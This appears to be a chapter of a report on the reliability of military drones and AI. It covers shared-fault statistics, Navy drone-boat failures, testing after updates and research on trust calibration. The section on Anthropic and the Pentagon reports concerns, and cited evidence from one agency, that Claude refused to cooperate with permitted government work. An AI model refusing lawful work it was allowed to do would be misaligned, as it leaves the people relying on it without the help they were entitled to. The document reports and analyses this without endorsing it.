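| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number lost per mission | 1 | 1 |
| Missions with no losses | 36% | 95% |
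| Missions that lose ten or more | About 1 in 90 million | 5% |
| Missions that lose all twenty | Practically none | 5% |

The second column describes a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables many units because they share software, data or a weakness. A commander can plan for losing one drone in twenty by sending a spare, but a spare with the same fault would not help if that fault disabled all twenty.

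Drones with a shared fault can also have an excellent record for a while. The twenty drones would have a 60 per cent chance of completing their first ten missions without a loss. The developer could then advertise 200 clean flights, which would rule out a failure rate above 1.5 per cent if the flights were independent. But when a fault affects every drone at once, each mission counts as only one trial, so the ten missions rule out only rates above 26 per cent.

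Real fleets have both shared and independent failures. If a shared fault causes a tenth of each drone's failures, the brigade will lose all twenty drones on about one mission in 200. So even a small shared weakness can matter more than all the independent failures combined.

Backup systems can share faults with the equipment they protect. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) proposes a separate monitor that checks each drone's mission computer. Its reliability estimate assumes that the monitor catches more than 99.91 per cent of dangerous faults and fails independently of the computer. The paper acknowledges that a shared power supply or clock signal could disable both, and that engineers have yet to verify the monitor's performance by deliberately introducing faults.

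Buying software from two companies may help, but probably less than it would if their failures were independent. If each company's software fails on 5 per cent of missions and the failures are independent, both will fail on one mission in 400. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment with 27 programs that students had written separately to the same specification. In a million test cases, the programs failed together much more often than they would have by chance, presumably because the same cases were hard for all the students. Two companies that train their software on similar pictures of tanks may likewise both miss a tank under the same netting.

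Remote operators' errors are less alike than those of autonomous drones. If one of twenty operators is tired and mistakes a tractor for a tank, the other nineteen may still recognise it. Training can make their errors more similar, as it did for the Patriot crews who had learned to fire early and trust the system. A larger weakness is that all twenty may depend on one satellite or ground station, so a single jammer could stop every mission. Operators will at least notice immediately that they have lost the link, whereas twenty autonomous drones could send the same wrong report for hours before anyone noticed.

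The brigade commander's staff can list everything her drones share, including the software version, the map, satellite navigation, the batch of batteries and the charging station. They should then ask what would happen if each failed during a mission. A few drones controlled through fibre-optic cables would make a good reserve, because neither a radio jammer nor a fault in the autonomous software would stop them.

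### Drone boats off California

In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that used Lattice, autonomy software from the American company Anduril. *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a Law in Action blog post, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. They became a hazard to other vessels, and crews spent the night towing them to shore. In a follow-up report, four sailors criticised the company and said its representatives had misguided the military. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

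The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen boats stopped. If each boat had an independent 5 per cent chance of stopping, 13 or more out of 30 would stop together about once in 1.5 billion attempts. A shared cause is far more likely, although neither account identifies it. Idling is sensible when one boat in open water cannot determine what to do, but many boats idling at once block the others.

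In August 2025 Reuters reported two more incidents. In a test that July, one drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another hit its side and vaulted over the deck. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea made the two boats. The other incident was the towing accident some weeks earlier, which involved a BlackSea boat. The captain of the support boat that capsized was rescued and declined medical attention.

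A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both incidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. If that is correct, testing each product separately might not have revealed the communication breakdowns. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety and capability of its product. Saronic, BlackSea and the Navy declined to comment on the incidents. A Pentagon spokesperson called the tests part of a "competitive and iterative approach".

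These incidents do not show that remotely controlled boats are more reliable. Reuters pointed out that Ukraine's successful sea drones are mostly remote-controlled, but the Americans were attempting the harder task of moving groups of boats without human command. A comparison would need the number of failures per hour at sea, which neither navy has published.

### Failed tests and the makers' replies

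Anduril's aircraft also had failures that year. Two of its Altius drones crashed during Air Force tests in Florida in November 2025, one after diving 8,000 feet, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. In January a Ghost X, a small helicopter drone, had spun out of control and landed near soldiers during an exercise in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor problem and said it had fixed it. An Army spokesman said the Ghost X had performed strongly in cold, in heat and at high altitude, but that soldiers had found its power management in extreme cold could be improved.

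Anduril replied that the reported incidents were isolated examples among hundreds of tests, and that failures were an unavoidable part of development. This is a fair defence of testing, because engineers who push a prototype until it breaks will record more failures than those who only fly it gently, and will probably end up with a better drone. But it does not support Anduril's earlier claim that Altius was ready for battle.

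The company said that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but did not give the results of those flights. The mean time between failures would be about 1,000 hours if the two Florida crashes were the only failures, but about 50 hours if there were 40. Reuters could not determine the number of failures, so a commander would have to ask for it.

### Drone boats in 2026

The Navy kept using drone boats. After an American helicopter crashed near the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026, a Corsair, a drone boat made by Saronic, helped rescue two service members. In July, three Corsairs struck a maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base. Military Times' *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* (2026) reports that this was the first time American forces had used sea drones in combat. An American official said that uncrewed systems had been effective, particularly in reducing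 risk to personnel.

BlackSea's boats also returned to the water. That month the Navy used one in its first live-fire exercise with this type of boat, during the sinking of an old warship off Hawaii, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). Operators can drive the boat manually or have it follow a target by radar, so commanders cannot tell from a successful exercise how much the software did.

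These missions show that the boats can do useful work, so last year's incidents are a poor reason to dismiss them. However, the reports omit the number of missions attempted or abandoned, so they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence bill would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. This would help, but officials would also need to record the hours operated without trouble to calculate rates.

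Larger vessels will have to run for much longer. In September the Navy announced contracts for 30 medium uncrewed vessels at around $40 million each (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs*). Seven companies' designs were still in sea trials at the time. According to *Prototype Warfare* (Richards), the Navy had asked for ships that could travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots in moderate waves. That voyage takes 100 hours, so a ship would need an MTBF of about 950 hours to complete nine voyages in ten.

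Demonstrations tend to be much shorter. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* reports that Anduril and the Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai ran an autonomous ship off California for about three and a half hours, in a demonstration that included emergency responses to system failures. Rehearsing failures is good practice, but a ship that failed every ten hours on average would still get through a demonstration of that length about 70 per cent of the time, and would almost never finish the long voyage.

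### What to test again after an update

Developers may fix a fault within days, but the existing test results are for the old version of the software. Retraining a recognition program on pictures of smoke, for example, can change how it responds to every picture, including those taken in clear weather.

Suppose testers run two versions of the river drone's software on the same 200 recorded scenes, half clear and half smoky. The old version is right on 90 clear scenes and 50 smoky ones, and the new version on 80 and 70. The total rises from 140 to 150, so the developer can honestly call the new version an improvement, but a brigade that works mostly in clear weather would be worse off with it.

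Repeating every test after every update would take too long, so testers should choose tests according to what changed.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Recognition software | Recorded scenes in every condition, including some the developer has not seen; confidence scores; a few live watches |
| Navigation or flight control | Landing, area limits, jammed satellite navigation, lost-link behaviour |
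| Radio or control software | Link failures at different points, abort commands, transfer of control between operators |
| Reporting threshold | False alarms and missed vehicles at the new setting |
| Camera or battery | Recognition with the new camera; endurance with the new battery |

Some faults appear only when the parts work together, so the tests after any change should include at least one complete mission. The drone-boat incidents are a good reason to include one even when the supplier has changed only one program.

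Updating a whole fleet on the same night also means that one programming mistake can cause failures across the fleet. The brigade could instead install the update on two of its twenty drones, fly them alongside the others for a week, and keep the old version ready to reinstall. This would expose frequent faults while the other eighteen drones remained usable, though a week may be too short to reveal rare ones.

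A commander can do this only if she knows an update is coming. In June President Trump required companies to get government approval before modifying, degrading or disabling AI that troops depend on, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. This requirement gives officials a chance to demand new tests, but it could also delay an urgent repair. Richard and colleagues warned that agentic systems can change without an update, so the staff should also set an expiry date for those systems' test results.

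### An enemy who learns

A failure that occurs once in 100 watches may be rare only because its cause is rare. For example, the river drone might fly home whenever it sees two bright flashes close together, because its software mistakes them for camera damage. If this happened on one watch in 100 during trials, when sunlight caught a windscreen, an enemy soldier who noticed the pattern could trigger it deliberately with a mirror.

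If an enemy discovers a trick that makes a drone fly home and uses it on half of the watches, the drone fails about 50 times as often. Its mean time between failures falls from 600 hours to about 12, even though its software has not changed. Once he has discovered the trick, he can use it against every drone with the same program. Human operators can be fooled too, but an operator who realises what happened can warn the others that evening, while the drones will keep flying home until engineers change the software.

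Russian jamming has defeated several drones that worked elsewhere. Anduril sent about 40 early Ghost drones to Ukraine, where they struggled against electronic warfare. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how terrain and jammed satellite navigation could disrupt flight plans. Anduril answered that everyone had trouble with jamming at the start of the war. It also said that its teams send out software updates in real time and that a newer model delivered in December 2023 had addressed the problems. Razom UA's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems* reports that Ukraine's security service stopped using Altius drones in 2024 because they often lost communications and missed their targets. Britain's defence ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian navy later received advanced Altius drones and was satisfied with them.

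These accounts show that an enemy can make a system much less reliable than its makers expected. They do not measure how quickly an enemy learns, because Russian forces were already jamming heavily when the drones arrived.

To notice such a change, the brigade should track recent failures as well as the total. If the drone fails twice in its first 200 watches and five times in the next ten, its overall failure rate is only about 3 per cent, but its rate over the last ten watches is 50 per cent. The staff should then look for a cause immediately.

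### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-known public argument about AI reliability in weapons concerns Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, rather than a specialized autonomous military system. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all limits on military use of Claude and allow every lawful use. Anthropic agreed to drop most limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

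Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, explained the first ban in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), writing that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that such weapons could not be relied on to show the judgement of trained troops without oversight and safeguards that did not yet exist. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical for defence, and said that the Pentagon had not taken up his offer to work together on making the models more reliable.

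The Pentagon mostly addressed who should decide how the armed forces use lawful technology rather than how reliable the technology is. At a meeting in February, Defense Secretary Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said he gave the company scenarios such as a hypersonic missile or a drone swarm, and it promised an exception for each. SecurityWeek quotes him as saying exceptions would not work because he could not predict every use of AI for the next 20 years. The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

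After Anthropic refused the terms, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and in March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Michael then made his own reliability argument, warning that Claude was a "black box" whose performance could drift as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the company might disable or alter it during operations.

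In August, Judge Rita Lin rejected the designation under one of the laws as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes undisputed evidence that a deployed Claude model does not change by itself and that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. To update it, Anthropic must train a new model, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test before use. This is a good answer to the worry that a model's behavior will drift, provided the tests resemble the model's real work.

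In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. It accepted the Pentagon's concern that troops could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The evidence included refusals at one government agency that had been using the commercial model rather than the national security version. The judges also found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the court to reconsider in October. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

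Both sides have a point about reliability, because a model can fail either by selecting the wrong target or by refusing a lawful order. But neither ruling establishes how often Claude or any rival would choose the right target, since the courts were deciding whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier, and neither side has published such a figure. Anyone who wants a frontier model to select targets has to show that it can, so the missing evidence counts against that use for now. Changing supplier does not solve the problem, since Amodei's objection covered frontier systems in general and the Pentagon conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

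### Frontier models and guidance software

In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho define frontier models as the most advanced general-purpose AI models, which developers train on large datasets for many applications. These models can interpret an order, make a plan and use other software to carry it out. By contrast, a Ukrainian guidance module only has to follow a chosen object, and the river drone's software only has to label vehicles.

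Narrow software is easier to test because it has fewer ways to fail. Testers can show a tracking module thousands of moving vehicles and count how often it loses them. For a frontier model that plans missions, they would also have to vary the wording of the order, the information available and the sequence of events, and count refusals as failures. Narrow software can still be unreliable, as the Patriot missile system's misclassifications showed, but testers can measure such errors more directly.

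Amodei's statement is therefore weak evidence against guidance modules, and he called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital. The modules' successes are equally weak evidence that a frontier model can choose targets. When a product contains both a guidance module and a frontier model, the commander should ask which one makes each decision. In Scout AI's demonstration, for example, a test of how well the drones steer would not test the large model's plan.

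## How people come to trust a system too much or too little

A brigade can know how often its drone's reports are wrong and still act on false ones. People with automation bias accept a machine's output without adequate checking. They may follow a false report, or overlook a vehicle because the machine didn't report it. People can also reject a machine that works well. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, give the example of Army drone operators who refuse to use a highly reliable automatic landing system. They land the drone by hand instead, which requires a long checklist and gives them more chances to make a mistake.

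### Counting reliance when the machine is right and wrong

To measure calibration, testers have to record whether each report was right and what the person did with it. Suppose they park vehicles around a training area so that they know the correct answers. The river drone sends 200 reports, half in clear weather and half in smoke, and at its usual rates 140 are right and 60 are wrong (all figures are invented). Two artillery officers separately decide which reports to pass to the guns.

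| | First officer relied | First officer overrode | Second officer relied | Second officer overrode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone right (140) | 112 | 28 | 126 | 14 |
| Drone wrong (60) | 36 | 24 | 12 | 48 |

Two error rates describe each officer:

over-reliance = wrong reports relied on / all wrong reports

under-reliance = right reports overridden / all right reports

The first officer's over-reliance rate is 60 per cent (36 / 60), and his under-reliance rate is 20 per cent (28 / 140). The second officer's rates are 20 and 10 per cent.

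A questionnaire could easily miss this difference. The drone was right 70 per cent of the time, and the first officer accepted 74 per cent of its reports while the second accepted 69 per cent. If both rated their trust at seven out of ten, both would look perfectly calibrated, even though the first would send three times as many false targets to the guns as the second.

Separating the results by weather shows where the first officer goes wrong. Suppose he accepted 78 of the 100 reports in clear weather and 70 of the 100 in smoke. He relied on the reports almost as much in smoke, although the share that were correct fell from 90 to 50 per cent.

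The second officer must have used more than the weather to decide which reports to accept. If she had accepted every clear-weather report and rejected every report in smoke, she would have passed on only 10 false targets but missed 50 real ones. She probably looked at the picture attached to each report. If the first officer's screen shows only a label and a map position, giving him a better screen may help more than teaching him about automation bias.

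Neither rate has a universal pass mark. The commander should allow less over-reliance among officers who fire based on the reports than among those who only use them to point another camera.

Testers need many wrong reports to measure over-reliance precisely. Even with 60, the first officer's true rate could be about 12 percentage points above or below the measured one. In clear weather the drone would have to send 600 reports to produce 60 wrong ones. Trainers can insert false reports to save time, but officers who notice that half the reports are false will become unusually suspicious, so the final measurement should use the drone's normal error rate. Trainers should also leave some vehicles visible in the pictures but unreported, because the table doesn't count what the officer overlooks when the drone reports nothing.

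This method works only when somebody can establish the right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have stretched the idea of calibrated trust to decisions whose goals, options and outcomes are not fully known. Testers can check whether an object was a tank, but if an AI system advises the brigade to abandon the crossing, nobody can observe what would have happened if the brigade had stayed. Calibration is therefore hardest to measure in this kind of decision support, where Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, judges that badly calibrated trust has its most serious consequences. A commander can still test the facts and forecasts behind such advice.

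### What questionnaires have found

Questionnaires mostly record what people believe about a machine, but how people behave also depends on the risk they see. *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) adds that most questionnaires interrupt the task or are given after it, when trust may already have changed.

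Researchers tried to narrow this gap with a trust score that people could update during the task. They asked 28 people, five of whom had experience operating drones, to supervise four or eight simulated drones looking for tornado survivors. The software sometimes recommended good flight paths and sometimes recommended paths that led through smoke or out of the search area. Participants could accept or reject a recommendation with or without inspecting it first. They behaved more trustingly when they reported higher trust. A score given during the task may therefore help to predict reliance, but it doesn't show whether the recommendation was worth relying on. Testers should also count checking separately, because an officer who checks a doubtful report has neither relied on it nor overridden it.

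In a study by the Army's aeromedical laboratory, Wilson and colleagues tested 22 trained drone operators, all sergeants or staff sergeants. The operators spent an hour controlling the camera of a simulated Gray Eagle, a large Army drone, to search a busy civilian area for a wanted person while a recognition aid alerted them to enemy armoured vehicles. The aid was 90 per cent accurate for half of the operators and 70 per cent accurate for the other half. Two established trust questionnaires showed no significant difference between the groups. But on two individual questions, operators with the better aid rated it as more consistent and said they were more inclined to believe it over themselves when uncertain.

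With only 11 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, and the differences on two of its many questions could have arisen by chance. The researchers recorded how the operators used the aid but did not report the results, so the study can't show whether either group relied on it appropriately. It also found that the most tired operators distinguished most sharply between the good aid and the poor one, although one might expect tired people to lean on any aid. But this result comes from dividing 22 people into six groups, with an average of fewer than four in each, which is too few for a commander to plan shifts around.

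In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), who worked at an Army weapons centre, tested a questionnaire intended to measure soldiers' trust in armed machines in combat. It asked soldiers to compare a machine with a "battle buddy", for example in avoiding friendly fire. The researchers gathered answers from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry and including some officers, at six events, which included a table-top exercise, mock battles and live firing. In a statistical analysis, the questions did not group as they would if they measured trust, and the researchers concluded that the questionnaire might not be a clear measure of it.

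The audio recorders that the researchers fitted to commanders and operators during exercises may yield more useful evidence. The researchers also watched equipment fail in front of its users. One live-fire event ended when all three drones had broken. Another stopped early because an armed four-legged robot malfunctioned when only four of its six users had completed a round of practice. The researchers were still analysing the data when they published, and they did not report results on calibration or separate results for officers.

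### First impressions of drone wingmen

A person's early experience with a system may affect how much he trusts it later. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, put 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience in an F-16 simulator. Some of the pilots had flown attack helicopters or trainers rather than fighters. Each participant directed four simulated drone wingmen against enemy air defences. On each mission the wingmen's combined sensors gave a confidence score for five radar signals, and the participant had to attack the real emitters and ignore the decoys. He then saw a message showing whether he had been right.

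Participants rated their trust in the system at an average of 3.8 out of 5 on missions that began with good recommendations and 2.4 on missions that began with bad ones. Trust did not change significantly when the quality of the recommendations changed partway through. If this result holds, a developer who starts every demonstration with easy targets may gain more trust than the system deserves. The finding needs repeating, because the study's mission schedule and its account of the results are inconsistent about which mission contained only bad recommendations and which began with good ones. CAE USA, a simulation and training company, funded the work and employed both researchers.

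The study gives little support to the idea that more trust makes pilots perform better. Scielzo and Lin write in their discussion that both of their trust measures rose with performance, but their results show no significant relationship for the live trust score. Scores on a questionnaire after each mission did rise with performance. This link is hard to interpret, because good recommendations would improve a pilot's results and raise his trust even if trust itself had no effect.

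### The public and officer cadets

To show that people favour advice because it comes from a machine, researchers have to compare their response to the same advice from a person. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn made this comparison in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew most.

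This suggests that a brigade's half-day introduction to AI could lead sceptics to trust it too much. But the participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, and the experiment compared people with different levels of knowledge instead of teaching them. The commander can test her own course by measuring officers' two error rates before and after it.

Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt surveyed about 800 Australian officer cadets and found many reluctant to deploy alongside fully autonomous lethal robots. The cadets were more willing when a person kept control. They were future commanders, but most had presumably never worked with such a weapon, and their stated reluctance doesn't show what they would do under fire with no other support available. None of these studies reports results for serving commanders, whose mistaken trust can affect every unit they order to use a system.

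### Air Combat Evolution

DARPA started its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 to see whether fighter pilots would let software handle a dogfight while they managed the wider battle. In August 2020 an AI pilot made by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five rounds of a simulated dogfight. The software had perfect information about its opponent's position, which a real aircraft would not have.

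According to Scielzo and Lin, the programme also measured trust in the cockpit, using pilots' interactions with the AI's interface and their eye movements. If a pilot keeps looking up from his own task to see what the aircraft is doing, he probably doesn't trust the software to fly it. Tracking these glances measures reliance without interrupting him. To measure calibration, researchers would also have to compare the glances with how well the AI was flying at the time, because a pilot who never looks up may have a reliable AI, or he may be trusting it more than is safe.

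DARPA and the Air Force moved the software into the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022. In September 2023 the software flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, and DARPA reported that the safety pilots aboard never had to switch it off. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the aircraft for about an hour in May 2024. Afterwards, according to the Associated Press, he said he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons. He had good evidence that the AI could fly the aircraft, but an hour in the air shows very little about whether it would choose the right target.

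DARPA has since started a programme on AI for longer-range combat with several aircraft, and the Air Force first flew two prototype drone wingmen in 2025. Advocates of such systems still often stress trust. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) quotes Michael Hiatt of Epirus, which makes directed-energy weapons against drones, arguing that crews need to trust their systems because they may have only seconds to respond. He wants people eventually to start the process and then stay out of it. According to Defense News, Kendall, now out of office, said in July that simulations and exercises would be key to building trust in the wingmen.

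Hiatt is right that a crew cannot investigate each target in a few seconds. The important decision is then the earlier one, whether to switch on the automatic mode, and crews can practise making it. But an exercise can increase trust whether or not the system deserves it. Kendall's simulations would teach pilots more if the wingmen sometimes made the mistakes that testers have seen them make.

### What improves calibration

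Some direct evidence supports exposing people to a system's failures in training. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey published an experiment in which 24 people used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process plant. Those who had seen the aid fail in training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but more checking did not always prevent people from following a wrong diagnosis. The result justifies including failures in training, but the sample was small and the task civilian, so it doesn't show how much safer a brigade would become.

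Telling people how accurate a system is can change their opinions more than their decisions. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes an Air Force-funded experiment in which 161 students supervised four simulated drones. In one condition, three drones always identified targets correctly and the fourth was right 70 per cent of the time. Students who didn't know this gave all four similar trust ratings, so the poor drone lowered trust in the good ones. Other students learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and received feedback after every answer. Their trust ratings followed the drones' accuracy more closely, but they were little better at identifying targets. Because they received both the accuracy figures and the feedback, the experiment can't show which changed their ratings.

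A warning about a system's limits had a similarly weak effect in a study of medical AI. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 British adults judged 15 AI predictions about skin lesions. They all saw a cancer score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the software. Some had also learned that rotating or blurring a picture could change the result. This warning had a small and inconsistent effect on how well participants' ratings matched the software's performance, and examples of good or poor predictions had no reliable effect.

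The participants did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either, but the researchers had not shown them the correct diagnoses. The river drone's users could have the same problem, because an artillery officer who never learns which vehicles were real may handle hundreds of reports without finding out when to doubt them. After an exercise, trainers can give each officer a table of his right and wrong decisions, broken down by weather. Few studies have tested such personal feedback on military staff, but it takes little extra work once the testers have recorded the answers.

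Explanations can make matters worse if people treat them as proof. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations raised trust without reliably improving decisions. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, confidence scores helped people adjust their trust in an AI model but did not make their final decisions more accurate. People can improve on a machine's answer only if they have information the machine lacks. The river drone's confidence scores could do harm, because they stay high in smoke, where its accuracy falls. A warning that half its reports in smoke are wrong would help the officer more than a score of 95 per cent.

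Designers can also make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Ventura and colleagues describe earlier work in which this reduced over-reliance, even when explanations were available. At the river, the officer could look at a picture and record what he sees before the screen shows the drone's label. This takes time, so it suits a report about a parked vehicle better than an alert about an incoming missile.

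Reminding people of the stakes may make them interfere more without improving their performance. In another of Shaw's experiments, 30 people each received $50 and defended an area alongside an automated partner. They stood to lose either $10 or $40 if they performed badly. Those with more to lose intervened more often in the partner's half of the area but did not score significantly higher. An officer told only that lives depend on his vigilance may likewise check everything and fall behind.

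### Whether predictability is enough

Heather Roff and David Danks, who study the ethics of military technology, argued in 2018 that soldiers need more than predictability before they can trust an autonomous weapon. Their argument has four steps:

1. People can trust an ordinary tool because it behaves predictably and reliably.
2. A weapon that deserves to be called autonomous will not be predictable enough for this kind of trust, because it has to respond to the complex and changing conditions of war.
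3. Soldiers therefore need a deeper trust, like the trust between people, which rests on understanding the weapon's values, beliefs and dispositions.
4. The armed forces currently buy weapons, train with them and deploy them in ways that don't let soldiers develop this understanding.

Roff and Danks's argument is strongest for situations that nobody tested. A sergeant can send a scout into an unfamiliar village because she knows what he is trying to do and how careful he is, even if she can't predict his route. But she couldn't tell from a weapon's success rate in the desert how it would behave in that village.

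The argument that unpredictable weapons require personal trust is weaker. A commander can have good grounds for using a weapon without predicting its every movement. She can know where a homing torpedo may go, how long it will run and how often it has attacked the wrong object in tests, even though she can't know which way it will turn. She needs justified reliance, meaning that evidence other than her feelings about the weapon supports using it for a given task within set limits.

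It is unclear how a soldier could learn a weapon's values except by watching what it does. If "cautious disposition" means that the weapon breaks off when it detects something unfamiliar, testers can count how often it does so in unfamiliar scenes. If it means more than that, the soldier cannot check whether she understands it correctly. Roff and Danks could reply that war always brings conditions outside the evidence. In those conditions, justified reliance requires the commander to keep the weapon out or get more evidence. She may lose a military opportunity, but personal trust would not make the attack any safer.

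### People as handlers

Nathan Wood, a philosopher, proposes a more practical relationship. In Wood (2026), *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, he compares opaque AI systems to military dogs. A dog's handler can't see how it reaches its decisions, but long experience tells him when it is likely to misbehave. Wood therefore thinks familiarity matters more than transparency, and he would give the handler of an AI system a part in each stage of its life:

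- During development, the handler watches the system learn, sees its mistakes and actively tries to trick or break it.
- On operations, he decides whether it is safe and lawful to use the system in the situation at hand, and refuses if it isn't.
- After a mission, he helps technicians to find out what went wrong and has a say in retraining.

Wood would also hold the handler responsible for what the system does, to prevent everyone involved from blaming the machine.

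Much of this proposal is sensible even without the comparison to dogs. A handler who has tried to fool the river drone with smoke, netting and plywood tanks will know more about its weaknesses than an officer who has watched only a successful demonstration. The training experiment with failures gives some support for this part. Wood also gives a named person the duty to refuse, which is useful if the commander lets that person do so.

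Familiarity can mislead, however. A dog changes little from one day to the next, but a software update can change how a drone behaves overnight. The handler's "gut feelings", which Wood values as a quick check, may then be based on the old version. Patriot crews in 2003 were also familiar with their system, but their training had taught them to trust it. Handlers need to find out regularly when their hunches were wrong, because otherwise experience may make them more confident but no more accurate.

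Wood acknowledges other limits to the comparison. A mistake can spread through a network of machines that share the same software, whereas a dog's panic affects only that dog. People may also become too attached to their machines. Wood cites reports of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. He suggests letting the handler keep the same AI program as its vehicles are replaced, so that losing a vehicle would not mean losing a partner.

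He also wants handlers to view AI systems as collaborators, whether or not the systems are agents. In one of Shaw's experiments with 60 people, presenting a partner as a teammate instead of a tool raised their trust ratings but did not improve their performance. In another, people who first set goals and clarified roles with their partner scored higher than people who had only played a computer game with it. A brigade should therefore spend its time deciding who checks which reports and who may call off a strike, and doesn't need to persuade anyone to see the drone as a teammate.

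A handler should be held responsible for sending the drone into smoke when he knew that half of its reports would be wrong. But he could not have prevented errors caused by a hidden fault known to the developer, or by an update nobody told him about. If the armed forces blame him for those errors, the developer and the officials who approved the system will have less reason to look for faults.

The brigade can test whether familiarity helps. It could train six officers as handlers, give six others the ordinary course, and show all twelve the same drone reports in clear weather and in smoke. If Wood is right, the handlers will over-rely and under-rely on the drone less often than the other six. A test with twelve officers could reveal only a large difference, but the brigade should still repeat it after the next software update. If the handlers' advantage disappears, they had learned how the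 old version behaved and need retraining before they advise anyone on the new one.

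## Authorising, limiting and withdrawing the system

A good handler can tell the brigade commander where her drone is weak, but the commander still has to decide whether to send it. Official approval settles only part of that decision. Reviewers in Washington look at a type of system, its tests and its intended use. They do not know which river the drone will watch, what the enemy there has learned about it, who will be on shift, or which software update the developer last installed, so the commander has to check these herself. Her unarmed drone may have no senior approval at all, because Directive 3000.09 exempts it.

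According to NDTV, the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April warns that relying on AI alone requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) suggest treating the problem as one of command. They think that "meaningful human control", a phrase common in debates about autonomous weapons, assumes simple machines and constant correction. Under mission command, which most Western armies profess, a commander instead states her intent, assigns roles, sets rules and constraints, and monitors progress. This is a useful outline for an order to send an autonomous system. But a lieutenant who finds refugees at the crossing will understand that the purpose of his orders no longer fits the situation. The drone's software will not, so its written constraints have to be tighter than the lieutenant's.

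### Three legal duties

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, places three duties on people who plan or decide on an attack. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) traces them to Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. The United States never ratified the protocol but recognises the same basic duties.

- **Distinction.** Attackers may aim only at military objectives. If the artillery officer has no good reason to think that a shape in the smoke is a military vehicle, he may not fire on it.
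- **Proportionality.** They may not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Destroying one empty lorry would hardly justify shelling a crowded ferry beside it.
- **Precaution.** They must take "all feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods of attack", in the treaty's words, which *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) quotes. If the officer can check a report with a second camera before he fires, he should do so.

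The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The commander must therefore judge in advance every attack the weapon could make within its area and time limits, which becomes harder as the area grows and the time lengthens.

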